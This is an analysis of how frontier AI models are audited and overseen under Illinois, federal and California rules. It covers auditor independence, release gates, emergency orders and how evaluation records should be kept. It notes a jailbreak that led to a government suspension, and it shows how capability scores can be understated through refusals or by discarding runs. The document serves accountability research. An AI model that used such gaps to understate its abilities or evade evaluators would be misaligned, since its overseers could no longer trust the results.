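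Distillation is a bigger gap. A small model trained on the output of a large one can pick up many of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Training a small model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the American threshold. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but SB 53 has no such rule, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definitions in the amended New York law no longer mention distilled models.

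A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt may succeed once it can run code, search the web and try a hundred times. Tools add no training compute, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is still below that figure after it gets them.

Finally, developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. R1, its reasoning model built on V3, came close to the best public OpenAI model of the time on mathematics and coding tests. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2028 would take a quarter of that in 2030, and a new developer could reach it without being covered.

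Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could not correct for this. The bill tells the Under Secretary of Commerce to take account of more efficient methods when setting the threshold, but lets her only raise it. Raising it could make sense if hundreds of harmless models came to exceed 10^26 operations, but she would need a new law to cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25.

### Capability and company size as alternatives

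A capability trigger would cover any model that could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. This is closer to what lawmakers care about, and it would cover distilled and unusually efficient models. But someone has to run the dangerous-capability evaluation before anyone knows whether the law applies. A developer that tested its model badly, or not at all, could conclude that it needed no auditor and so avoid the audit that might have exposed the problem.

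Training compute is a weak indicator of danger, but a developer knows the figure in advance and can't reduce it by writing easy test questions. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This combination seems better than either method alone, provided that officials have enough staff to notice qualifying models below the threshold.

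Coverage can also depend on company size, measured by revenue or spending. These figures are easy to establish from accounts, and they show who can afford an audit. A trigger based only on the company could cover everything it builds, including small and unreleased models. None of the American laws goes this far, because their frameworks and audits concern only frontier models.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A well-funded laboratory could spend $3 billion on a powerful model, sell nothing, and not need an audit in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test but covers only companies that meet both tests, so even its low revenue threshold of $50 million would exclude this laboratory. Covering companies that meet either test would close the gap. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports another concern, a "regulatory cliff" where duties begin suddenly at a threshold.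 Companies would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold, which is much easier to do with a training run than with sales.

### Yearly audits and the events between them

Both American audit duties follow a fixed schedule. A yearly audit is predictable and doesn't depend on the developer admitting that something important has happened. But risk changes with events, and most events trigger only a report by the developer, not an audit.

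| Event | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| New model released, or existing one substantially modified | The developer publishes its own report | The same; officials may also order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a substantial modification |
| Internal use | The developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months | A similar summary goes to the Under Secretary; IVO assessments also cover internal use |
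| Capability threshold crossed | No audit | The IVO must report within seven days if the change undermines an earlier finding |
| Critical safety incident | The developer reports within 72 hours | The same; officials may also order an extra assessment of a very large developer |

Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois does not define "substantial modification." Each developer decides what counts as one and must explain in its own framework how it does so. A developer could therefore treat a major new tool as a routine update and publish nothing.

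The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new way to fine-tune the model, a new feature, and the release of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. This definition is a better starting point because it includes changes that require no training. But it is partly circular, since deciding whether a modification is substantial requires knowing whether a new assessment is necessary. It also does not clearly cover retraining a model without changing how it is deployed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write more detailed criteria.

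Release is also late to start examining a model. Under all these American texts, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others, so it can use a model internally for months without having to publish a report. During that time the model may already write code or run experiments for the company, and it could help build its successor. OpenAI, for instance, warned about Astra's cyber abilities weeks before releasing the model. The quarterly summaries give the government some information about this period, but developers write them and the public does not see them.

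No American text triggers a compliance audit when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a trigger would be useful because a developer that declares a model Critical is admitting that its safeguards now matter more. But it would also slightly discourage that admission, since a developer could avoid the extra audit by concluding that the model remained below the threshold, as Anthropic concluded for Opus 5.5 and new biological weapons. Extending the trigger to models that come close to the threshold would reduce this incentive.

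### From a release in January 2028 to a report in April 2029

The Illinois law does not say which period a yearly audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. If developers follow the custom of financial audits and choose the calendar year, the first cycle might go like this:

1. On 15 January 2028, a developer releases a model and publishes its own summary of the risk assessment.
2. During 2028 it hires an auditor, and they agree that the audit will cover the whole year.
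3. On 31 December 2028 the audited period ends, and the auditor finishes checking records and interviewing staff over the next 11 weeks.
4. On 16 March 2029 the developer receives the signed report.
5. By 15 April 2029, at the end of the 30 days allowed for publication, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The public would wait 15 months for an independent report covering the release. The wait could be shorter if the developer chose an earlier period. It could also be longer, because the law sets a deadline for publishing the report but none for completing it.

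Fifteen months is a long time compared with the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by 12 June, and it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 102 days later, with Opus 5 in between. Fifteen months is more than four times as long. By April 2029, many customers might have stopped using the model that the auditor examined.

A late audit still has some value. It can show that a company skipped tests it had promised, and if the company used the same staff and procedures for later models, the finding probably applies to those too. Managers who know that an auditor will eventually read the records may also take more care in January. But a late audit can't help anyone decide whether to rely on the January model while it is new.

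The six-monthly IVO reports would arrive sooner. If a very large developer released a model the day after one report, the next report would be due within six months, and the public would see it about a month later. But if Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first IVO with room for a client got its licence that December, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not appear until the middle of 2029.

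### Whether release should wait for the audit

A release gate would bar a developer from releasing a model until an outsider had approved it. Sexton (2026) argues for one in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, pointing out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them. He notes that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked before its release. Soder and Oueslati make a similar comparison with EU rules for syringes and boilers, and add that small companies building on a model have too little bargaining power to demand proof of its safety themselves.

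Another argument for requiring approval is that a company that delays a model it has doubts about on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't delay. If every company had to wait, a cautious one would be less likely to lose customers.

Sexton also argues that, without a gate, the government currently improvises. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had discovered a jailbreak and reported it to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government issued no such order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had made the model safe.

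One argument against a gate is that it would delay releases. Sexton concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years, while AI companies release models every few months. Even a ten-week audit would take up most of the 102 days between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Delay also creates a safety risk, since some users waiting for a new model would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. If the gate also applied to substantial modifications, it could delay an update that made a model safer.

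Waiting would also put pressure on the auditor. While a product worth billions of dollars is on hold, every extra question is expensive for the client, who also pays the auditor's fee. An extra fortnight matters much less for a report that comes out a year later. Giving the decision to a government agency would avoid the fee problem but create a risk of political favouritism. Developers might also respond to a gate by using powerful models internally for longer, since it controls only release.

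It is also hard to decide what an auditor must find before a developer can sell a model. An auditor could probably check within weeks whether the developer complied with its framework, but a model could then pass even if the framework was too weak. If the auditor also had to find the framework adequate, permission to sell the model would depend on a judgement for which there is no agreed measure.

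The objections to a full audit before every release are persuasive, but they are weaker where a release cannot be undone. If a company offers a model through its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model when an auditor finds a problem. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a critical report 15 months later does not affect those copies. The FRONTIER Act reflects this difference by listing the release of weights as a substantial modification, but it requires only the developer's own report at that point. A short independent check before publishing the weights of a frontier model would be much less burdensome than a full audit before every release, and it would apply where a later audit helps least.

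### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let releases go ahead but give the government power to step in when a danger is urgent. Under the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk at a very large developer would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

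The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

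A developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, only five of the 45 days would remain for the Secretary to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the Secretary could issue a new provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

These orders reach further than a release gate in some ways, because they can stop training or internal use. They also normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained in substantial part on its output, so they would cover distilled models that the bill's compute threshold misses. The bill would make the orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That should make surprises like the Fable 5 directive less likely, although a government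 could still claim a different reason for acting.

The main weakness of emergency orders is that the government has to find evidence of danger and show at a hearing that it is adequate, whereas a gate would require the developer to produce evidence of safety before release. Developers below the very large tier would have no IVO to warn the Secretary, who would depend on incident reports, whistleblowers and the government's own tests. The word "imminent" could also cause problems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A broad reading would cover any model that is materially risky today, while a narrow one would require signs that a particular disaster is approaching, by which time a suspension might come too late.

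## Who carries out the audit

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor every year, but no established profession does this work. Two founders of an AI assurance company write in The Korea Times that Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and forbids shared financial interests, but provides no licence, register or board that could discipline a bad auditor. The founders would profit from a bigger market for audits, but they describe the law correctly. Developers will be able to choose from several kinds of organisation, each with a serious weakness.

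### The candidates

| | Technical skill | Independence | Capacity | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Strong on records and internal controls, weak on frontier models | Detailed professional rules, but clients choose and pay them | Large | Only what an audit law or contract gives them |
| Specialist evaluators | Strong on testing models, less practised at auditing companies | Often rely on developers for access | Small | Only what an audit law or contract gives them |
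| Licensed IVOs | Depends on the licensing criteria | A condition of the federal licence | None licensed yet | A right to records, staff and systems under the federal bill |
| Government institutes | Varies by country | No fees from developers, but exposed to politics | Small in the United States | Voluntary access in the United States |

An accounting firm or a specialist evaluator could also apply to become an IVO.

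Accountants know how to trace a decision through a company's files and find out who approved it. In the invented example of the 38% score, they could easily confirm that the company kept its promises but might well miss the 20 refusals. Accounting firms can hire people who would notice the refusals, but some firms have commercial ties to developers. In 2024, for instance, PwC agreed to become the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

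Specialist evaluators such as METR and Irregular would probably spot the refusals, but they have less experience checking whether a whole company followed a written plan. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, recommend that audits also examine the incentives inside AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Specialists are also scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) says that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

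The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. An accounting firm could then check the records and sign the report, while a specialist examined the tests. This is probably the most practical arrangement for the first few years, but the person who signs may not fully understand the tests, which are the most important part of the work.

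Government institutes don't need fees from developers, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. The American institute, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften findings the technology industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring more money.

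CAISSI also has no power to compel developers to provide a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a wider release. As Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains, the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A better-funded CAISSI might be more useful checking private auditors' work than performing every audit itself.

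### What independence requires

An auditor is independent of a developer if it meets four conditions:

1. **Financial.** Neither party owns part of the other or has lent it money, the auditor does not rely on the developer for a large share of its income, and the fee does not depend on the findings.
2. **Personal.** Nobody on the audit team recently worked for the developer, is seeking a job there, or has a close relative whose position the audit could affect.
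3. **No review of one's own work.** The auditor did not design, run or advise on anything that it now has to judge.
4. **Secure access.** The developer cannot cut off the auditor, or stop it from publishing, because it dislikes the findings.

Illinois covers part of the financial condition. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make payment depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same two rules for compliance auditors. These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but they do not stop a developer from replacing its auditor the year after a critical report.

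Neither text limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company, or a similar client, provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years. An IVO that worked only for very large AI developers could not stay below that figure, because there are only about five of them. Even if all five hired the same IVO and paid equal fees, each would provide 20% of its income. Specialist IVOs would need other customers, such as banks or hospitals, to avoid depending on one developer.

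According to Mondaq, California's AB 1405 prohibits an audit when a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, and it bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit.

The 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor. Moves in the other direction may matter more, because AI companies pay very well and an auditor hoping for a job at one has a reason to be lenient. In financial auditing, US law disqualifies a firm from auditing a client if a member of its audit team takes a senior finance post there within a year of working on the audit. AI audit laws could easily include a similar rule.

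### An evaluator with research ties

Suppose a developer wants a nonprofit laboratory to perform the Illinois audit. The laboratory takes no money from the developer, but it has published two papers with the developer's safety team and gets free access to the developer's models, worth $2 million a year. It also designed a cyber test that the developer's framework relies on, and one of its researchers worked for the developer until 18 months ago.

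A joint paper is not a financial interest, so the Korea Times article goes too far in treating research relationships as the arrangement that Illinois forbids. The $2 million of free use is harder to classify. It is valuable, but "financial interest" normally means something like shares or a loan, and the laboratory has neither. The developer could therefore reasonably argue that the hire is legal in Illinois. Under AB 1405's wording, however, the joint research and the free use could both count as interests likely to impair objectivity.

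The former employee meets California's 12-month rule. But the laboratory would be reviewing its own work if it judged the quality of its cyber test. It could still check whether the developer ran the test, and another auditor could examine the test itself.

The biggest problem is that the laboratory needs access to the developer's models for its next paper, and could lose that research if its report is harsh. It should not sign this audit, even if its researchers are honest. It could audit a different developer, or give technical evidence to an auditor who has no such ties and who discloses the laboratory's ties.

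This answer has a drawback, because people with research ties often understand the models best. Subcontracting would not automatically solve the problem under the federal bill, since subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest requirements as the IVO. Officials could write those requirements to allow disclosed research ties in a supporting role but forbid them for the organisation that signs.

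An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR was not paid for its work on Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic controlled its access to the model. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

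Anthropic itself proposed stricter terms in its June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review, as long as it protected confidential information.

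### California's register and voluntary verifiers

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, making California the first state to regulate who may audit AI. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register if they audit the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would include audits of whether a developer followed its safety framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. Evaluators could probably continue to run capability tests without registering, provided they make no finding on legal compliance.

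To register, an auditor supplies its certifications, a description of its services, the laws it audits against and its standard procedure. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the limitations of the audit, which should make a clean report harder to misread. Officials can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. These rules make auditors easier to identify and hold to account, but an auditor can register without passing any test of its ability to judge a biological or cyber evaluation.

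SB 813 addresses auditors' skill by creating a voluntary class of independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must show that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable measures and methods. Once designated, an IVO must report every year on its methods, its governance and the funding sources that bear on its independence. Developers get a modest incentive to use the system. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This protects developers much less than immunity would, and a court would still have to decide how much weight to give an audit that missed the fault.

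Newsom's order N-9-26, of 18 September, speeds up the implementation of both laws. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asks for expert advice on further measures, including whether to place IVOs inside developers' laboratories and whether to have outsiders verify developers' frameworks and risk assessments.

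The expert group's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, the deadline in the order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. The agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of technology.

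The report recommends that licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) continually assess the largest developers, replacing voluntary verification. The IVOs would turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. California could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own.

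Another recommendation is a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If a developer can negotiate how much work the auditor does, the surcharge could discourage a thorough audit by making every extra week of checking more expensive. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise the money without this effect.

None of these recommendations is binding. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has welcomed the report. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to make it effective immediately.

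### Federal licences and how to lose one

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, only independent verification organizations (IVOs) would need a licence. The auditors who perform the yearly compliance check would have to have demonstrated competence, much as in Illinois. A large developer below the top tier could therefore keep using an unlicensed auditor.

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit its proposed methods, its staff's qualifications, and its plan for keeping up with new technology. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, which is stricter than having no ties to one client. Officials would have to define independence carefully. IVOs would presumably depend on fees from AI developers, so the rule cannot sensibly exclude everyone who takes the industry's money.

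The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, for example, it misled officials about its methods, lost its independence, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. The most unusual ground for revocation is that models the IVO verified fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", even if no disaster has occurred. In that case, the IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the models fell short because the developer did not make the correction.

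This gives an IVO a strong reason to look for problems, but it may also encourage defensive reports. An IVO could list 60 possible weaknesses and later point to whichever one had caused trouble, while the developer struggled to tell which five mattered. The bill reduces this problem a little by protecting the IVO only if the correction it recommended was adequate, so a vague warning would not be enough.

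Officials may also hesitate to use the power. If only three IVOs are licensed and one loses its licence, the other two may lack the staff to take on its clients. Financial regulators have faced a similar problem since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving four firms to audit most of the largest American companies. The bill would make the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report yearly on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence. The reports would give Congress some warning of a shortage but would not create new auditors.

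### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for a long period, with access similar to an employee's. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers have them. Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

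An evaluator embedded in the company can see decisions as staff make them. In the earlier timetable, the public waited 15 months for an auditor's report on a January release. An embedded evaluator might notice in the first week that staff had left out a promised test, while there was still time to run it.

The pledges leave much to the companies' discretion. A developer that chooses its evaluator and can end the arrangement does not meet the condition of secure access. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking that evaluators have full editorial control and the same access as the developer's safety staff, and that each company admit several evaluation groups.

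Evaluators may also become too friendly with people they see every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally moves them after at most seven years, partly to keep them objective. AI companies change much faster than power plants, so a shorter limit would make sense. Unlike the nuclear inspectors, who work for the government, an embedded AI evaluator could also lose their job if their organisation loses the contract.

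On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". It may persuade companies to hire auditors before any law requires them to, but a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would risk only embarrassment.

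### Whether auditors go easy on the companies that pay them

A company that chooses its auditor can replace a strict one, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had described being careful because they wanted companies to "let us back in". Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a favourable rating.

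An auditor also has reasons to be strict. Its reputation is part of what it sells, and a developer may want to find a fault before its customers do. Statements about pressure are not enough to establish which motive is usually stronger, so evidence from other industries is useful.

The best experiment took place in Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group and left 240 under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

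The treatment changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The treatment made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and pollution at the treatment plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the difference came mainly from their incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors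 with good ones.

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, even when the regulator has approved the auditors, as it had there. It applies most directly to AI audits where someone can repeat the measurement, for example by rerunning a fixed set of tasks, and less directly to judgements of adequacy.

The effect may differ in size for AI audits. Pollution auditors competed for cheap, routine jobs, and some were paid barely enough to take proper measurements. An AI auditor would probably earn much more per client and have a more visible reputation to protect, but it would also have fewer clients, so losing one would do it more harm. Since the researchers introduced their changes together, the trial did not measure how well random assignment or central payment would have worked alone.

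The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, found serious deficiencies in 39% of the financial audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest audit firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct. These rates do not represent all audits, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones.

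These results show that even licensed auditors with detailed standards often sign too early. They do not show that payment by clients is the cause, because clients paid for all the audits, which leaves no comparison group. Overwork or difficult accounts could have caused many of the same deficiencies. The more useful lesson for AI is that auditors' work needs to be inspected too, and in Illinois nobody will have that job.

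### Assigned auditors, shared funds and repeat checks

Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor most directly addresses the auditor's incentive to avoid criticising its client. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would lose little by criticising a developer that had no say in its next contract. This could work even with only three IVOs, although conflicts of interest might sometimes leave just one eligible for a given developer. However, a government that assigned auditors could send a friendly one to a company it favoured. A lottery among qualified IVOs would give officials less room to do this than case-by-case selection.

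Paying evaluators from a pooled fund is a popular proposal. Siegel Singh wants companies and governments to pay them this way, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. But a shared fund does little if each developer still picks its auditor, because the auditor would need to please the developer to get the work. Someone other than the developer should therefore assign the auditors paid from the fund.

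Insurers could also pay for audits. Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, got early support from insurers. They had good reason to want strict tests because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building. AI insurers would have a similar reason only if they agreed to cover catastrophic losses, which could be more than they could afford.

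Rotating auditors has more limited benefits. It prevents an auditor from getting too comfortable with a client, and a new auditor may find what the old one missed. But learning how a frontier developer works takes time, so changing auditors every year would waste much of the scarce expertise. American accounting rules require the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years but let the firm stay. For AI, replacing the lead auditor after two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

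Repeat checks seem especially valuable, but regulators can't simply copy the Gujarat method of repeating a sample of audits. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so checking a sample was enough to keep auditors alert. If five AI developers each have one audit a year and officials repeat 10% of the audits, they will repeat one every two years. Rechecking part of every audit would be better.

Suppose an auditor approves 100 separate items, such as test scores and signed decisions, and is wrong about 10 of them. If an inspector rechecks 20 items at random, the chance that all 20 are sound is

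(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

The inspector therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the auditor is wrong about only one item, the chance falls to 20%. Officials should therefore always recheck the few items that matter most and sample the rest. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but it would not require routine rechecking.

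Making auditors liable for careless work would give them another reason to be strict. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect them from almost all liability if a catastrophic risk materialised. Nobody could sue an IVO that had a licence when it assessed the model, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that met its obligations and followed the official guidance would not be liable. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue at all, even if the IVO had lied about the model. The IVO could lose its licence for lying, but the bill's section on IVOs provides fines only for developers.

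Some protection from liability is reasonable, because an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any auditor owns and few organisations would accept unlimited liability. Congress could cap the amount instead of abolishing most claims. German law, for example, caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence. A similar cap, with no limit for deliberately false reports, would still let a small IVO buy insurance for honest mistakes.

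## What developers must record and what auditors may see

An auditor can check only what the developer has kept and is required to show. An evaluation may be a year old when an Illinois auditor reviews it, and the staff who ran it may have left. A good record would let a competent outsider repeat the evaluation and confirm or reject its conclusion.

International Standard on Auditing 230 requires financial auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand it. Records of a dangerous-capability evaluation also need to be detailed enough for an outsider to run the evaluation again.

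### The evaluation record

Suppose that the invented developer has the following file on its 38% score.

| What the record should contain | What the developer kept | What an auditor can do about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | A copy of the version it tested three weeks before release, but no list of later changes | Test both versions |
| Tasks and scoring rules | All 100 tasks and the answer key | No gap |
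| Elicitation | A note reading "standard prompt, no tools", without the prompt | Nothing, because the wording is lost |
| Number of attempts | One per task | Run more |
| Human baseline | None | Pay experts to take the test |
| Full transcripts | Final answers only | Rerun the tasks, though this gives new transcripts, not the old ones |
| Threshold fixed in advance | 50%, in a file from two months before the test | No gap in timing, but the file gives no good reason for the number |
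| Failed and abandoned runs | Only run 4, with no trace of runs 1 to 3 | Nothing, unless backups exist |
| Reasoning from score to decision | "Below threshold, no action", with the executive's signature | Ask the executive, and hope for an accurate memory |

An auditor with the model and the tasks can make up for several of these gaps later, but she can't recover the original prompt, the missing runs or a reliable account of the executive's reasons, because that evidence existed only when the staff did the work. So nobody could confirm that 38% was a fair result or that the executive knew about the 20 refusals.

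The missing runs matter because scores vary. Suppose that the model's average score over many runs is 52%, above the threshold, and that the standard deviation between runs is 4 points. The lowest of four runs is on average about 1.03 standard deviations below the mean:

52 − (1.03 × 4) ≈ 48

A company that kept only its lowest score would usually have a result below the 50% threshold without falsifying anything. Runs may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a software crash, but the company could prove this only with a record.

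An auditor also needs to know the spread between runs to interpret a repeat. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2). A repeat score of 43% would then be consistent with the original 38%, while a score of 55% would be hard to attribute to chance. The developer's file contains only one run, so the auditor cannot estimate the spread from it.

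### The STREAM reporting standard

Developers publish part of such a record in their model reports, or system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for these reports after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, which scores would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer.
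2. Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, how people or AI systems graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed.
3. Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for drawing out performance.
4. Performance: typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
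5. Baseline: who the human test-takers were and how they scored, or why there were none.
6. Interpretation: the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting the results, and any notable disagreements.

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For the criterion on thresholds, for example, the developer must at least state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges, justify them, and state whether it set them before or after the test. In the sample text, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher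 score would be only weak evidence of danger, because the multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work.

If the invented developer had followed STREAM, it would have disclosed the active safeguards, and readers would have known that the 38% came from a model that could refuse to answer.

STREAM covers only how well a developer reports chemical and biological question sets and similar benchmarks, not human uplift trials or red-teaming. A bad test could earn full marks if the developer describes it completely. Developers also need to include only one example answer, whereas an auditor needs all the transcripts. STREAM is therefore a sensible minimum for public reports, but an audit record should go further.

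### What happened when its authors applied STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report for at least one test. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the findings that would have led the company to a different conclusion about danger.

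Accounts of individual tests scored lower than the combined figure. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, the test of published laboratory procedures, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and its account of a set of long-form biology questions met 8 of 22. The best-documented test met 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

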